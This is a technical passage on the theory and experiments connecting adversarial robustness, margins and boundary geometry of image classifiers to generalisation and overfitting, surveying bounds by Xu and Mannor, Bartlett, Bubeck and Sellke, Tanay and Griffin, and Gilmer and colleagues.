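A later paper, *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), replaces K, the total number of cells, with the number of cells that contain training data, though a logarithm of K remains. If the 60,000 examples with twenty features occupied only 100 of the two million cells, the new bound would be about 0.5 at δ = 0.01, instead of 7. But if each image is in its own cell, which is likely when the cells are small and the images have many pixels, the bound is above 1 again.

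Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, computed this improved bound for 20 ImageNet networks using 10,000 cells, and got values between 1.34 and 1.53. The number of cells only partly explains why the bound was so large. When the loss is either 0 or 1, a single cell that contains one correctly and one incorrectly classified example can make e equal to 1, its maximum. This happens even to the best possible classifier whenever the classes overlap, since it still makes some mistakes.

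Than and colleagues therefore replaced the largest difference in loss with the average difference within each cell, which lowered the bound to between 0.55 and 0.92. A third version, which uses only the average loss in each cell, gave 0.44 to 0.63 for networks with true error rates of roughly 16% to 30%. These values are informative only in that they are below 1. However, the researchers estimated the averages from 50,000 labelled validation images, and anyone who has those images can measure the error directly. These bounds also don't use adversarial distance, because they average over each cell instead of taking the worst case.

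### Guaranteed distances from output scores

The margin argument needs a distance that is certain to hold. The bound behind CLEVER divides the winning score's lead by a limit on how fast that lead can shrink near one input. The same division works with a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, which limits how far the vector of scores can move per unit of perturbation:

L2 distance ≥ lead / (√2 · L)

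The √2 is needed because the winning score can fall while a rival score rises. The weights give a crude upper limit on L. A layer can stretch distances by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU units don't stretch them further, so L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. If each of ten layers can double distances, L is at most 1,024, and a lead of 10 guarantees a distance of only 0.007. The true distance may be far larger, because consecutive layers usually stretch different directions the most.

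*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) proves several such lower bounds. The tightest uses the steepest slope in the neighbourhood of the training input, which is hard to compute. The loosest multiplies the Frobenius norms of the layers (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If a ten-layer network has 100 units per layer and every layer preserves length, the product of spectral norms is 1 but the product of Frobenius norms is 10 billion.

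They then put the guaranteed distance into Xu and Mannor's theorem. To keep the number of cells down, they assume that the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension k, and they count only the cells needed to cover it. Leaving out the δ term, the gap is at most

√( 2 ln 2 · N · (2C/γ)^k / n )

where N is the number of classes, C is a constant that describes the manifold's size and shape, and γ is a distance that every training point is guaranteed to exceed. The number of pixels has disappeared, and so have the depth and width of the network, except through their effect on γ.

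The bound is still very sensitive to γ. For ten classes, 60,000 images and k = 10, it is 0.49 when γ equals C. Halving γ multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32, to about 16. The bound is therefore useful only when the margin is comparable to the scale of the whole manifold. Real margins are much smaller than that, which is why adversarial examples exist.

### Spectral margin bounds

Bartlett and colleagues avoid covering the input space. Their bound measures how complicated the network is, and it closely resembles the one for support vector machines. With high probability, the test error is at most

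share of training points with output margin ≤ γ  +  roughly ‖X‖ · S / (γn)

Here γ is a threshold on the output margin rather than a distance. ‖X‖ is the root of the sum of squared input lengths, or about √n times the length of a typical input. "Roughly" covers constants, logarithmic factors and a small confidence term. S is the network's spectral complexity. In the simplest case it is

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

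where L is now the number of layers, sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of its weight matrix. The product is the crude Lipschitz bound again. The ratio γ/S is therefore a pessimistic stand-in for adversarial distance, reduced further by the second factor. It can't be inflated by scaling up the weights, because that raises the output margin and the product together.

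This bound, too, is far above 1 for practical networks. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so with 50,000 images the second term is about 0.13 · S/γ before constants and logarithms. In the ten-layer example the product is 1,024 and the second factor is at least 10^(3/2) ≈ 32, so output margins would have to exceed 4,000 to bring this term below 1. Than and colleagues note that the weight norms in such bounds are often huge. Zhao (2026) notes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a bound that holds for a whole class of models at once can be valid but "numerically loose" for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

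Bartlett and colleagues therefore use the bound to compare networks rather than to produce a single number. They trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. The raw output margins of the two networks looked similar, but once divided by spectral complexity, the margins of the network trained on random labels were clearly smaller. This fits the theory, although random labels cause far more extreme overfitting than a practitioner is likely to meet. Later work tested margin measures on more realistic sets of networks.

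They also added random noise to the images, which flipped the label of 5.86% of the 100 lowest-margin images and 0.04% of high-margin ones. This suggests that the output margin is some guide to stability under random noise, but they did not search for the smallest perturbation that would flip the label.

### The law of robustness

The bounds so far start from a large distance and conclude that the test error is low. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, start from a model that fits noisy training data and ask how smooth it can be. They consider models with p adjustable parameters that predict a number from d features, where the labels contain noise of variance σ². If a model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount η, it has fitted part of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

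(η/σ) · √( nd / p )

Fitting n points in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. With 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of order 10, and lowering it to order 1 takes about 6 million parameters.

The proof needs the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. Suppose the labels are randomly +1 or −1. A smooth function can't take both values often, so it takes at least one of them with probability below about exp(−d/L²), where L is the Lipschitz constant. The chance that a given function fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like a collection of about exp(p) distinct functions, so some function in it is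 likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compare this law with an experiment on MNIST in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension of the digits is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. They describe the comparison as "highly speculative", partly because the experiment measured robust accuracy on test data under the L-infinity norm, while the law concerns training error and the L2 norm.

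*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law for inputs that concentrate less tightly, mixtures of different groups, models with several outputs, and samples that depend on one another over time. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption and gives a much weaker bound for any bounded data, of order n^(1/d) for n points in d dimensions. For 60,000 points, that is 3 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784, so it constrains very little.

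A Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so typical inputs can have large distances even when the constant is large. Peter reports a version by von Berg and colleagues (2026) that bounds distance directly, for a classifier that fits all n training examples and comes from a finite class. Here p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. If p is at least n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). Size alone does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work on random features, a family of models that stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

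How all this relates to performance on perturbed test data was, in Bubeck and Sellke's words, "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared loss. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and training loss T, then perturbations of size up to ε can raise its training loss to at most (√T + Lε)². No function can have a true loss below the noise σ², with or without perturbations. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least

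σ² − (√T + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. For a steeper function with Lε = 0.3, the guaranteed gap is zero. The guarantee is strongest for smooth functions because a smooth function that has fitted noise also has low error on perturbed training data, so smoothness does not undo overfitting. This is compatible with Xu and Mannor's theorem, since a smooth function can fit noise only where training points are too sparse for the theorem to be informative.

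More and colleagues also asked whether robust generalisation requires a larger Lipschitz constant than the earlier laws do. Over the whole class of functions, the bound is still of order n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, it also depends on the size of the perturbations.

### A distance bound from the slope at one input

*Neural Expansion* (2026) offers a different account of generalisation. Its basic quantity is the generalisation interval, the distance one can travel from an input in a given direction before the decision changes. The shortest interval over all directions is the adversarial distance. The paper's Theorem 4 bounds it from below:

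distance ≥ (q − τ) / (√c · ‖W‖ · σ₁)

Here q is the output margin, c is the number of classes and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the last layer. σ₁ is the largest factor by which the earlier layers stretch a tiny perturbation of this input. τ limits the error from treating the network as linear around the input. With q = 10, τ = 1, c = 10, ‖W‖ = 2 and σ₁ = 5, the distance is at least 0.28.

Using the slope at one input avoids the huge products in the spectral bounds, but τ becomes the difficult part. The formula is a certificate only if someone can prove that the linear approximation holds all the way to the boundary, and the approximation can fail if the network bends sharply near the input.

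The theorem concerns only distance, and the paper's link to test accuracy is experimental. Over ten epochs (passes through the training data) of an MNIST network, average interval length and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. Both rise during training, as many other quantities do, so this is weak evidence that one explains the other. Between epochs 1 and 50, the average interval grew from about 7 to 11.5, but the intervals in the most sensitive directions shrank. Adversarial distance depends on those directions, so it may well have fallen while the network was learning to generalise.

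### Why the converse does not follow

The results rest on different quantities and assumptions, and only some of them bound test error.

| Result | Quantity it uses | Main assumptions | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | L2 distance to a flat boundary | independent examples, inputs of limited length | test error, from above |
| Xu and Mannor | variation of the loss within cells | independent examples, cells fixed in advance | generalisation gap, from above |
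| Sokolić and colleagues | guaranteed distance of every training point | the same, plus inputs on a low-dimensional manifold | generalisation gap, from above |
| Bartlett and colleagues | output margin divided by spectral complexity | independent examples | test error, from above |
| Bubeck and Sellke | training error and number of parameters | independent examples, noisy labels, isoperimetry, weights of limited size | Lipschitz constant, from below |
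| *Neural Expansion* | output margin and slope at one input | a known limit on the linear approximation error | adversarial distance, from below |

The first four results become weaker as the margin shrinks. When the margin is small enough, the upper bound exceeds 1 and is equally compatible with a gap of zero and a gap of 50 points. Than and colleagues state directly that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust learning algorithm.

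By the contrapositive, if a network's generalisation gap is larger than the bound for margin γ allows, then, barring an unlucky sample, some of its training points must lie closer than γ to the boundary. So when the bound is informative, severe overfitting implies that some distances are small. But small distances can have other causes, so they do not establish overfitting. Similarly, the law of robustness implies that a model with too few parameters must be steep somewhere if it fits noise, but not that a steep model has fitted noise.

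Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", but this does not imply that models that generalise have large adversarial distances. Weak robustness means that the average loss hardly rises when a typical fresh sample replaces the entire training set. It does not require any single input to be far from the decision boundary, so a model can be weakly robust with arbitrarily small adversarial distances.

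## Why a small distance can coexist with few errors, and a large one with many

The theorems allow a classifier that almost never errs to have tiny adversarial distances. They also allow a classifier with large distances at every training point to do no better than guessing on new inputs. Both kinds of classifier are easy to construct, and researchers disagree about how closely real networks resemble the first kind.

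### Boundary tilting

Suppose that every "yes" input is the point (1, 0) and every "no" input is (−1, 0). A linear classifier computes the score x₁ + t·x₂ and answers "yes" when it is positive. The two points score 1 and −1 for every value of t, so accuracy is always perfect. But the weight vector (1, t) gets longer as t grows, so the L2 distance shrinks:

distance = 1/√(1 + t²)

At t = 0 the distance is 1. At t = 10 it is about 0.1, because moving from (1, 0) to roughly (0.99, −0.10) reaches the boundary. The second feature is zero in all the data, so the two classifiers make the same predictions on any test set drawn from the same source.

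Real features usually vary at least a little. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, then at t = 10 it typically shifts the score by about 0.1, and an error would require a shift ten times as large. At t = 30 the distance is 0.033 and the error rate is about 0.04%. At t = 100 the error rate reaches 16%. Tilting raises the error rate substantially only when the distance is almost as small as the spread of the data in the tilted direction.

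Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, propose that adversarial examples arise because a model's decision boundary can separate the classes cleanly where it cuts through the data manifold and still run close to the manifold elsewhere. A small step off the manifold can then cross the boundary.

They measure tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average is closer. The deviation angle is the angle between that classifier's weight vector and the weight vector of the classifier being studied. In the example, the nearest-centroid classifier has t = 0, and t = 10 gives a deviation angle of 84°. For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive

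mean distance = ½ · (gap between the class averages) · cos(deviation angle)

Misclassified points count as negative distances. In the example, the gap is 2 and the cosine of 84° is about 0.1, so the formula gives 0.1 again.

Tilting a classifier's decision boundary by a large angle can change few of its decisions. Tanay and Griffin take data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilt the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction. Only 0.2% of inputs change class, although the typical distance from an input to the boundary falls about sixfold.

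### Does overfitting cause the tilt?

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilting of the boundary to overfitting. The training loss of a support vector machine depends on each point's score, which is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When regularisation keeps the weight vector short, the loss falls as any training point gets further from the boundary, so training increases the mean distance. When the vector can grow, correctly classified points stop contributing to the loss, and training concentrates on the few points still on the wrong side. Tilting the boundary is often the easiest way to fit those points.

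The first test used artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. 5% of the images were then replaced with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. The boundary of a regularised support vector machine barely tilted. An unregularised one fitted every training image, and its boundary tilted by 87°. Its minimum distance in the training set, which is the margin in the classical bound, was the largest possible, but its mean distance was very small.

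They then trained support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST at seven levels of regularisation. The table shows the results for both problems, with the third column calculated from the cosine formula.

| Classifier | Deviation angle | Mean distance as a share of the nearest-centroid classifier's | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images, regularised | 3° | 99.9% | 2.2% in training |
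| Artificial images, unregularised | 87° | 5% | none in training |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4° | 99.7% | test error above its minimum |
| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 83° | 13% | almost none in training, test error above its minimum |
| 3s and 7s, each pixel normalised | 86° | 8% | 1.2% in testing |
| 3s and 7s, whitened | about 90° | almost zero | 1.5% in testing |

At the three weakest levels of regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose. The weight vector also came to look like random noise, because it relied increasingly on directions in which the digits hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin conclude that the strongest adversarial examples are symptoms of overfitting and that proper regularisation avoids them.

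Tanay and Griffin's own results limit that conclusion. As regularisation was reduced from the strongest level to the middle one, the boundary tilted further and distances shrank, but test error fell to its lowest value. They recognise this and attribute only the tilt beyond the most accurate classifier to overfitting. But someone who has only the distance can't tell whether a classifier is past that point.

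The last two rows of the table are a more serious problem. Normalisation puts all pixels on a common scale, and whitening does the same for the main directions of variation in the data. Tanay and Griffin chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy after each step, and both classifiers did slightly better than those trained on raw pixels. Yet after whitening, the adversarial perturbations were around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel units, because whitening had magnified directions with almost no variance and the classifier relied on them heavily. Tanay and Griffin put these examples in the category they attribute to overfitting, but the classifiers performed well on new digits, and the preprocessing is enough to explain the tiny distances.

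Tanay and Griffin's evidence for deep networks is mainly that the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep image network, are faint and look like noise, as are those that fool an overfitted support vector machine. In 2018 they added an experiment with LeNet on MNIST. Raising the weight decay, a form of regularisation, from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, nearly closed the gap between training and test error, and made the perturbations larger. This fits their account, but the result comes from one small network on an easy data set, and they report that weight decay seems to help less as models become more non-linear.

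Tilting alone also explains only perturbations that leave the data manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that this can't be the full explanation, because researchers have found adversarial examples on the manifold too. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Testing either idea requires measuring the directions in which nearby boundaries lie, as some work on predicting generalisation does.

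### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity rather than overfitting, arguing that many small changes add up. If a linear classifier has n features and weights of average size m, an FGSM perturbation of size ε changes the score by εmn. An L-infinity limit on the perturbation stays the same as features are added, so with enough features, even a perturbation too small to see can change the score a lot.

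Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the number of features, so the relative change stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a support vector machine on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations of L2 size 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The average change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the perturbations looked equally conspicuous.

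They also argue that linear behaviour isn't sufficient. On the artificial images, before any were replaced with noise, a linear classifier learned to ignore the noisy half. The only way to fool it was to turn the black half grey and then white, which made the image a member of the other class.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A linear classifier might have weights of +1 or −1 and take as input an image of 10,000 pixels, each also +1 or −1. If every weight matches the sign of its pixel, the score is 10,000, and an attacker has to change every pixel by 1 to bring it to zero. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to those of the pixels, most contributions cancel and the score is typically around 100, so a change of 0.01 per pixel is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum is correct in both cases, but a small change per pixel is enough only when natural inputs line up poorly with the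 weights, which is what tilting means for a linear classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that most increased its error. They stress that this model has little capacity and was fitted well, so overfitting is an unlikely cause. Tanay and Griffin reply that these perturbations are plainly visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, unlike the faint noise that fools GoogLeNet.

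There is better evidence that deep networks share some of their weaknesses with linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits to fool a deep network, then tested two shallow models on them. When the deep network and softmax regression, which is linear, both misclassified a digit, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the other shallow model, which is strongly non-linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the mistakes that different models share.

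This agreement, like the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, is hard to explain if each network tilted to fit its own noisy training points. It would be less surprising if the tilt came from low-variance directions in the data, as it did after whitening, because networks trained on different samples of the same data would share those directions. Tilting could therefore be common in deep networks even if overfitting is not its main cause.

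### Large distances and 50% error

A large distance can also coexist with many errors, for example when training points are drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and labelled by coin flips. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training point, classifies every training point correctly. On new inputs with coin-flip labels it is wrong half the time, so the generalisation gap is 50 percentage points.

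Its distances on the training set are still large. Each point has a length of about √1000 ≈ 31.6. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 44.7 here. The boundary between two points with different labels runs halfway between them, so it is typically about 22 from each. With 1,000 training points, the closest point with the other label is a little nearer than usual, so the distance to the nearest boundary is about 21.

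Distances at new inputs are far smaller. A new input x is also about 45 from every training point, so the nearest points with each label are almost equally far away. If a is the nearest training point and b is the nearest one with the other label, the distance from x to the boundary between them is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

With one training point per label, the difference in the numerator is typically around 110 and the denominator is about 89, so the average distance is about 1. With more training points the average distance is even smaller, because the distances from x to the nearest point of each label are then more nearly equal.

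This doesn't contradict Xu and Mannor's theorem, because their argument requires new examples to fall in the same small cells as training examples. Here the decision never changes within distance 21 of each training point, but new inputs are about 45 away and virtually never fall within that radius.

The failure seen in the extreme case of random labels can also occur when the labels follow a simple rule. Suppose one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. A typical point on the outer sphere is 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore gets the outer sphere wrong. Unless the training set is astronomically large, it labels nearly all new inputs as inner and is wrong on about half of them. Yet its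 training points are about 0.8 from its boundary, while a perfect classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 has points only 0.15 away.

The two examples show that a large training distance doesn't prove good generalisation, although ordinary image networks don't behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers and their training distances are not large compared with the gaps between images. Measuring distances at held-out inputs would have revealed that the random-label classifier generalises poorly.

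### Random noise and worst-case noise

A network with a small adversarial distance may still cope well with random noise. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to each feature. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the decision, and that part also has standard deviation s. The probability of a flip is therefore

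Φ(−r/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For a 1% flip rate, r/s must be 2.33, so s is 0.43r.

Because the noise has a component in every direction, its total length is about s√n for n features, which is much more than s. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. Noise that flips the decision 1% of the time is therefore about 0.43 × 388 ≈ 167 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. The perturbation can be this much shorter because it lies entirely in the direction that changes the decision, and very little of the random noise lies in that direction.

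*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that, in a broad class of problems, classifiers typically resist random noise but are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Passing a random-noise test is therefore weak evidence of a large adversarial distance.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extend the comparison to curved boundaries. They also consider an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For a flat boundary, projecting the most damaging direction onto this subspace leaves about √(m/d) of its length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the adversarial distance. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only about 10, so a mostly random perturbation can still be small enough to escape notice.

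They prove that a similar relation holds if the boundary doesn't bend much. They measure curvature using the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For slices with 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius has to be at least about 500 times the adversarial distance. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, it has to be more than 750,000 times that distance, a condition that is hard to check.

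The relation held well for the slices that Fawzi and colleagues tested. They measured four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. In random slices with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest successful perturbations were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted. Plots of the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. These results support treating the boundary as flat out to about ten times the adversarial distance, but purely random noise requires hundreds of times that distance, a range these experiments didn't cover.

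### Errors in noise as a sign of short distances

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it to predict the adversarial distance from the error rate μ in Gaussian noise:

distance = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with s = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, the formula predicts an error only 0.23 from the clean image. The networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly came close to this prediction, so their errors on noisy images are enough to explain how near the adversarial examples were.

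The formula also shows why sampling can't establish that a distance is large. If a flat boundary is 5 away, noise with s = 0.6 causes an error less than once in 10¹⁵ samples.

For curved boundaries, Ford and colleagues rely on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the noisy copies.

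The theorem concerns noisy copies rather than the clean image. A classifier could be correct within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with s = 0.1 almost always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8. It exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate in noise is about 1%, as in the earlier example, but the clean image has an adversarial distance of 5.71 instead of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires.

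Real boundaries don't usually look like this, but they don't always fit the flat picture either. Ford and colleagues found one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small L-infinity perturbations but was less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary network.

The errors linked to a small distance occur on noisy images, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A network can make these errors even if it has no generalisation gap on clean images, so a small distance does not by itself indicate overfitting.

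### Adversarial spheres

A stronger claim would link short distances to errors on ordinary test data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, proved such a link for the two concentric spheres. They measured the distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on the same sphere. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average of this distance is at most roughly

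Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds just 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 0.10 above the equator. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about 0.10, although two random points on the sphere are 1.41 apart. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

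Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from the two spheres. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but an attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs and various sizes, using training sets of different sizes. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest value that the theorem allows for that rate, so the distance could not have been much larger unless the network made fewer errors.

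The distance in the theorem is to the nearest error on the data manifold, whereas adversarial distance is usually measured to the decision boundary in any direction. A perfect classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere, so its distance to the nearest error is infinite. Its adversarial distance is only 0.15, the gap between the inner sphere and the boundary. Because the theorem is about errors on the data manifold, they can't be caused by the boundary tilting into the empty space around the manifold.

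One of the three designs was a simple network that adds up weighted squares of its inputs, which suits the problem exactly. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network classifies every point correctly only if all of them fall within a certain range. They all did after training on 50 million points, but most fell outside the range after training on one million, even though the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point depends on all 500 coefficients, so their errors cancel, but an attacker can choose a point that depends mainly on the faulty ones.

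In that experiment, too little training data led to adversarial examples, as the overfitting account would predict. But the generalisation gap was too small to measure, so a short distance revealed a fault that had no practical effect on test accuracy. More training didn't always help either. When the researchers started a network at a perfect solution and continued training, average test loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training minimises average loss, which a few very bad points hardly affect.

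### Does geometry force short distances on real images?

The sphere theorem is an instance of concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes this as the tendency, in many high-dimensional spaces, for most of the probability to lie very close to any large enough set. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that in every such space, a classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations. For example, if the n features are independent, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them.

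Whether this applies to photographs depends on how concentrated they are. Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST by treating the 1% of digits furthest in the direction of greatest variation as errors. The average distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow distances about five times as large at a similar error rate.

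They also placed a flat boundary across a direction of low variance. It cut off only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance was 0.084. This is a simple example of boundary tilting. On MNIST, the location of a classifier's errors greatly affects the distance. It has no effect on the uniform sphere, because every direction there has the same variance.

Later work estimated concentration on other image sets directly from samples. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) searched for sets of images that could hold a given share of errors while staying as far as possible from the remaining images. It concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) obtained tighter estimates by searching over sets with flat boundaries. It concluded that concentration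 is not the main cause of vulnerability on the benchmarks it examined. Neither paper provides a classifier that achieves the distances its estimates suggest are possible. Both searches also ignore the images' labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues are essential to finding the true limit.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data place much of their probability in regions of very small volume. The proof uses the fact that shrinking a high-dimensional region slightly removes almost all of its volume. For example, when the radius of a ball in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 shrinks by 1%, only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume remain. Natural images are plausibly concentrated in such small regions, because their manifold is so thin.

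## Experiments that make networks overfit and measure their tolerance of perturbations

Tanay and Griffin made support vector machines overfit by weakening their regularisation, and the adversarial distances shrank. Other researchers have run similar experiments on deep networks, varying something known to affect overfitting, such as the number of training images, the amount of regularisation or the share of wrong labels, and keeping everything else the same. If overfitting makes networks less robust to perturbations, the networks with the largest generalisation gaps should be the least robust.

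Deliberately changing how much a network overfits gives stronger evidence than comparing unrelated networks, because the experimenter controls the cause. But the changes used to increase or reduce overfitting can also affect the decision boundary directly. Weight decay, for example, limits how steeply a network's output can change, whether or not the network would have overfitted. A pattern that appears with one kind of change but not another may therefore come from the change itself rather than from overfitting.

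### Sixteen networks trained on CIFAR-10

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained eight versions each of VGG and ResNet, two standard designs for image networks. The versions differed in the number of training images (45,000 or 5,000), regularisation (several forms or none) and number of parameters. Their generalisation gaps, measured on validation images, ranged from 7 to 54 percentage points.

They then measured each network's accuracy on increasingly perturbed copies of its training images, without retraining it. They perturbed the images with FGSM, random Gaussian noise, a standard set of corruptions such as blur and bad weather, and a spatial attack that tries several small shifts and rotations of an image to find one that the network misclassifies.

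Pavlitskaya and colleagues introduced two scores to summarise how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows in equal steps. The first is the largest drop in accuracy between neighbouring steps, and the second is the sum of squared deviations from a straight line. They introduced these scores because well-fitted networks mostly lost accuracy gradually and evenly, while a sudden drop seemed typical of overfitted ones.

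Neither score measures adversarial distance. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 100% to 40% at the first step and stays there, while another's stays at 100% for three steps and falls to 40% at the fourth. Both have a largest drop of 60 points, but the second network tolerates much larger perturbations. A network that loses accuracy quickly but evenly has no deviation from a straight line.

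FGSM did not distinguish VGG networks with small gaps from those with large ones. A network with a gap of 7 points had a largest drop of 28.0 percentage points, and one with a gap of 29 points had a largest drop of 27.6. The difference in pixel scale between regularised and unregularised networks can't fully explain this, because a third network, with the same scale as the first and a gap of 31 points, also had a largest drop of 27.6.

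The table compares networks that differ only in the number of training images, which avoids the problem of pixel scales. Each cell gives the values for 45,000 and then 5,000 images, in percentage points.

| Network | Generalisation gap | Largest drop, FGSM | Largest drop, shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, regularised | 7 → 31 | 28 → 28 | 26 → 51 |
| VGG, unregularised | 29 → 46 | 28 → 60 | 59 → 73 |
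| Larger VGG, regularised | 10 → 42 | 10 → 34 | 29 → 50 |
| Larger VGG, unregularised | 23 → 54 | 25 → 45 | 61 → 84 |
| ResNet, regularised | 8 → 49 | 18 → 34 | 39 → 49 |
| ResNet, unregularised | 8 → 44 | 18 → 30 | 25 → 75 |
| Larger ResNet, regularised | 12 → 50 | 26 → 34 | 32 → 60 |
| Larger ResNet, unregularised | 17 → 46 | 16 → 24 | 39 → 54 |

With less data, the largest drop grew in seven of the eight pairs under FGSM and in all eight under shifts and rotations. So the drop under FGSM depended somewhat on training set size, even though it did not distinguish a VGG network with a small gap from one with a moderate gap.

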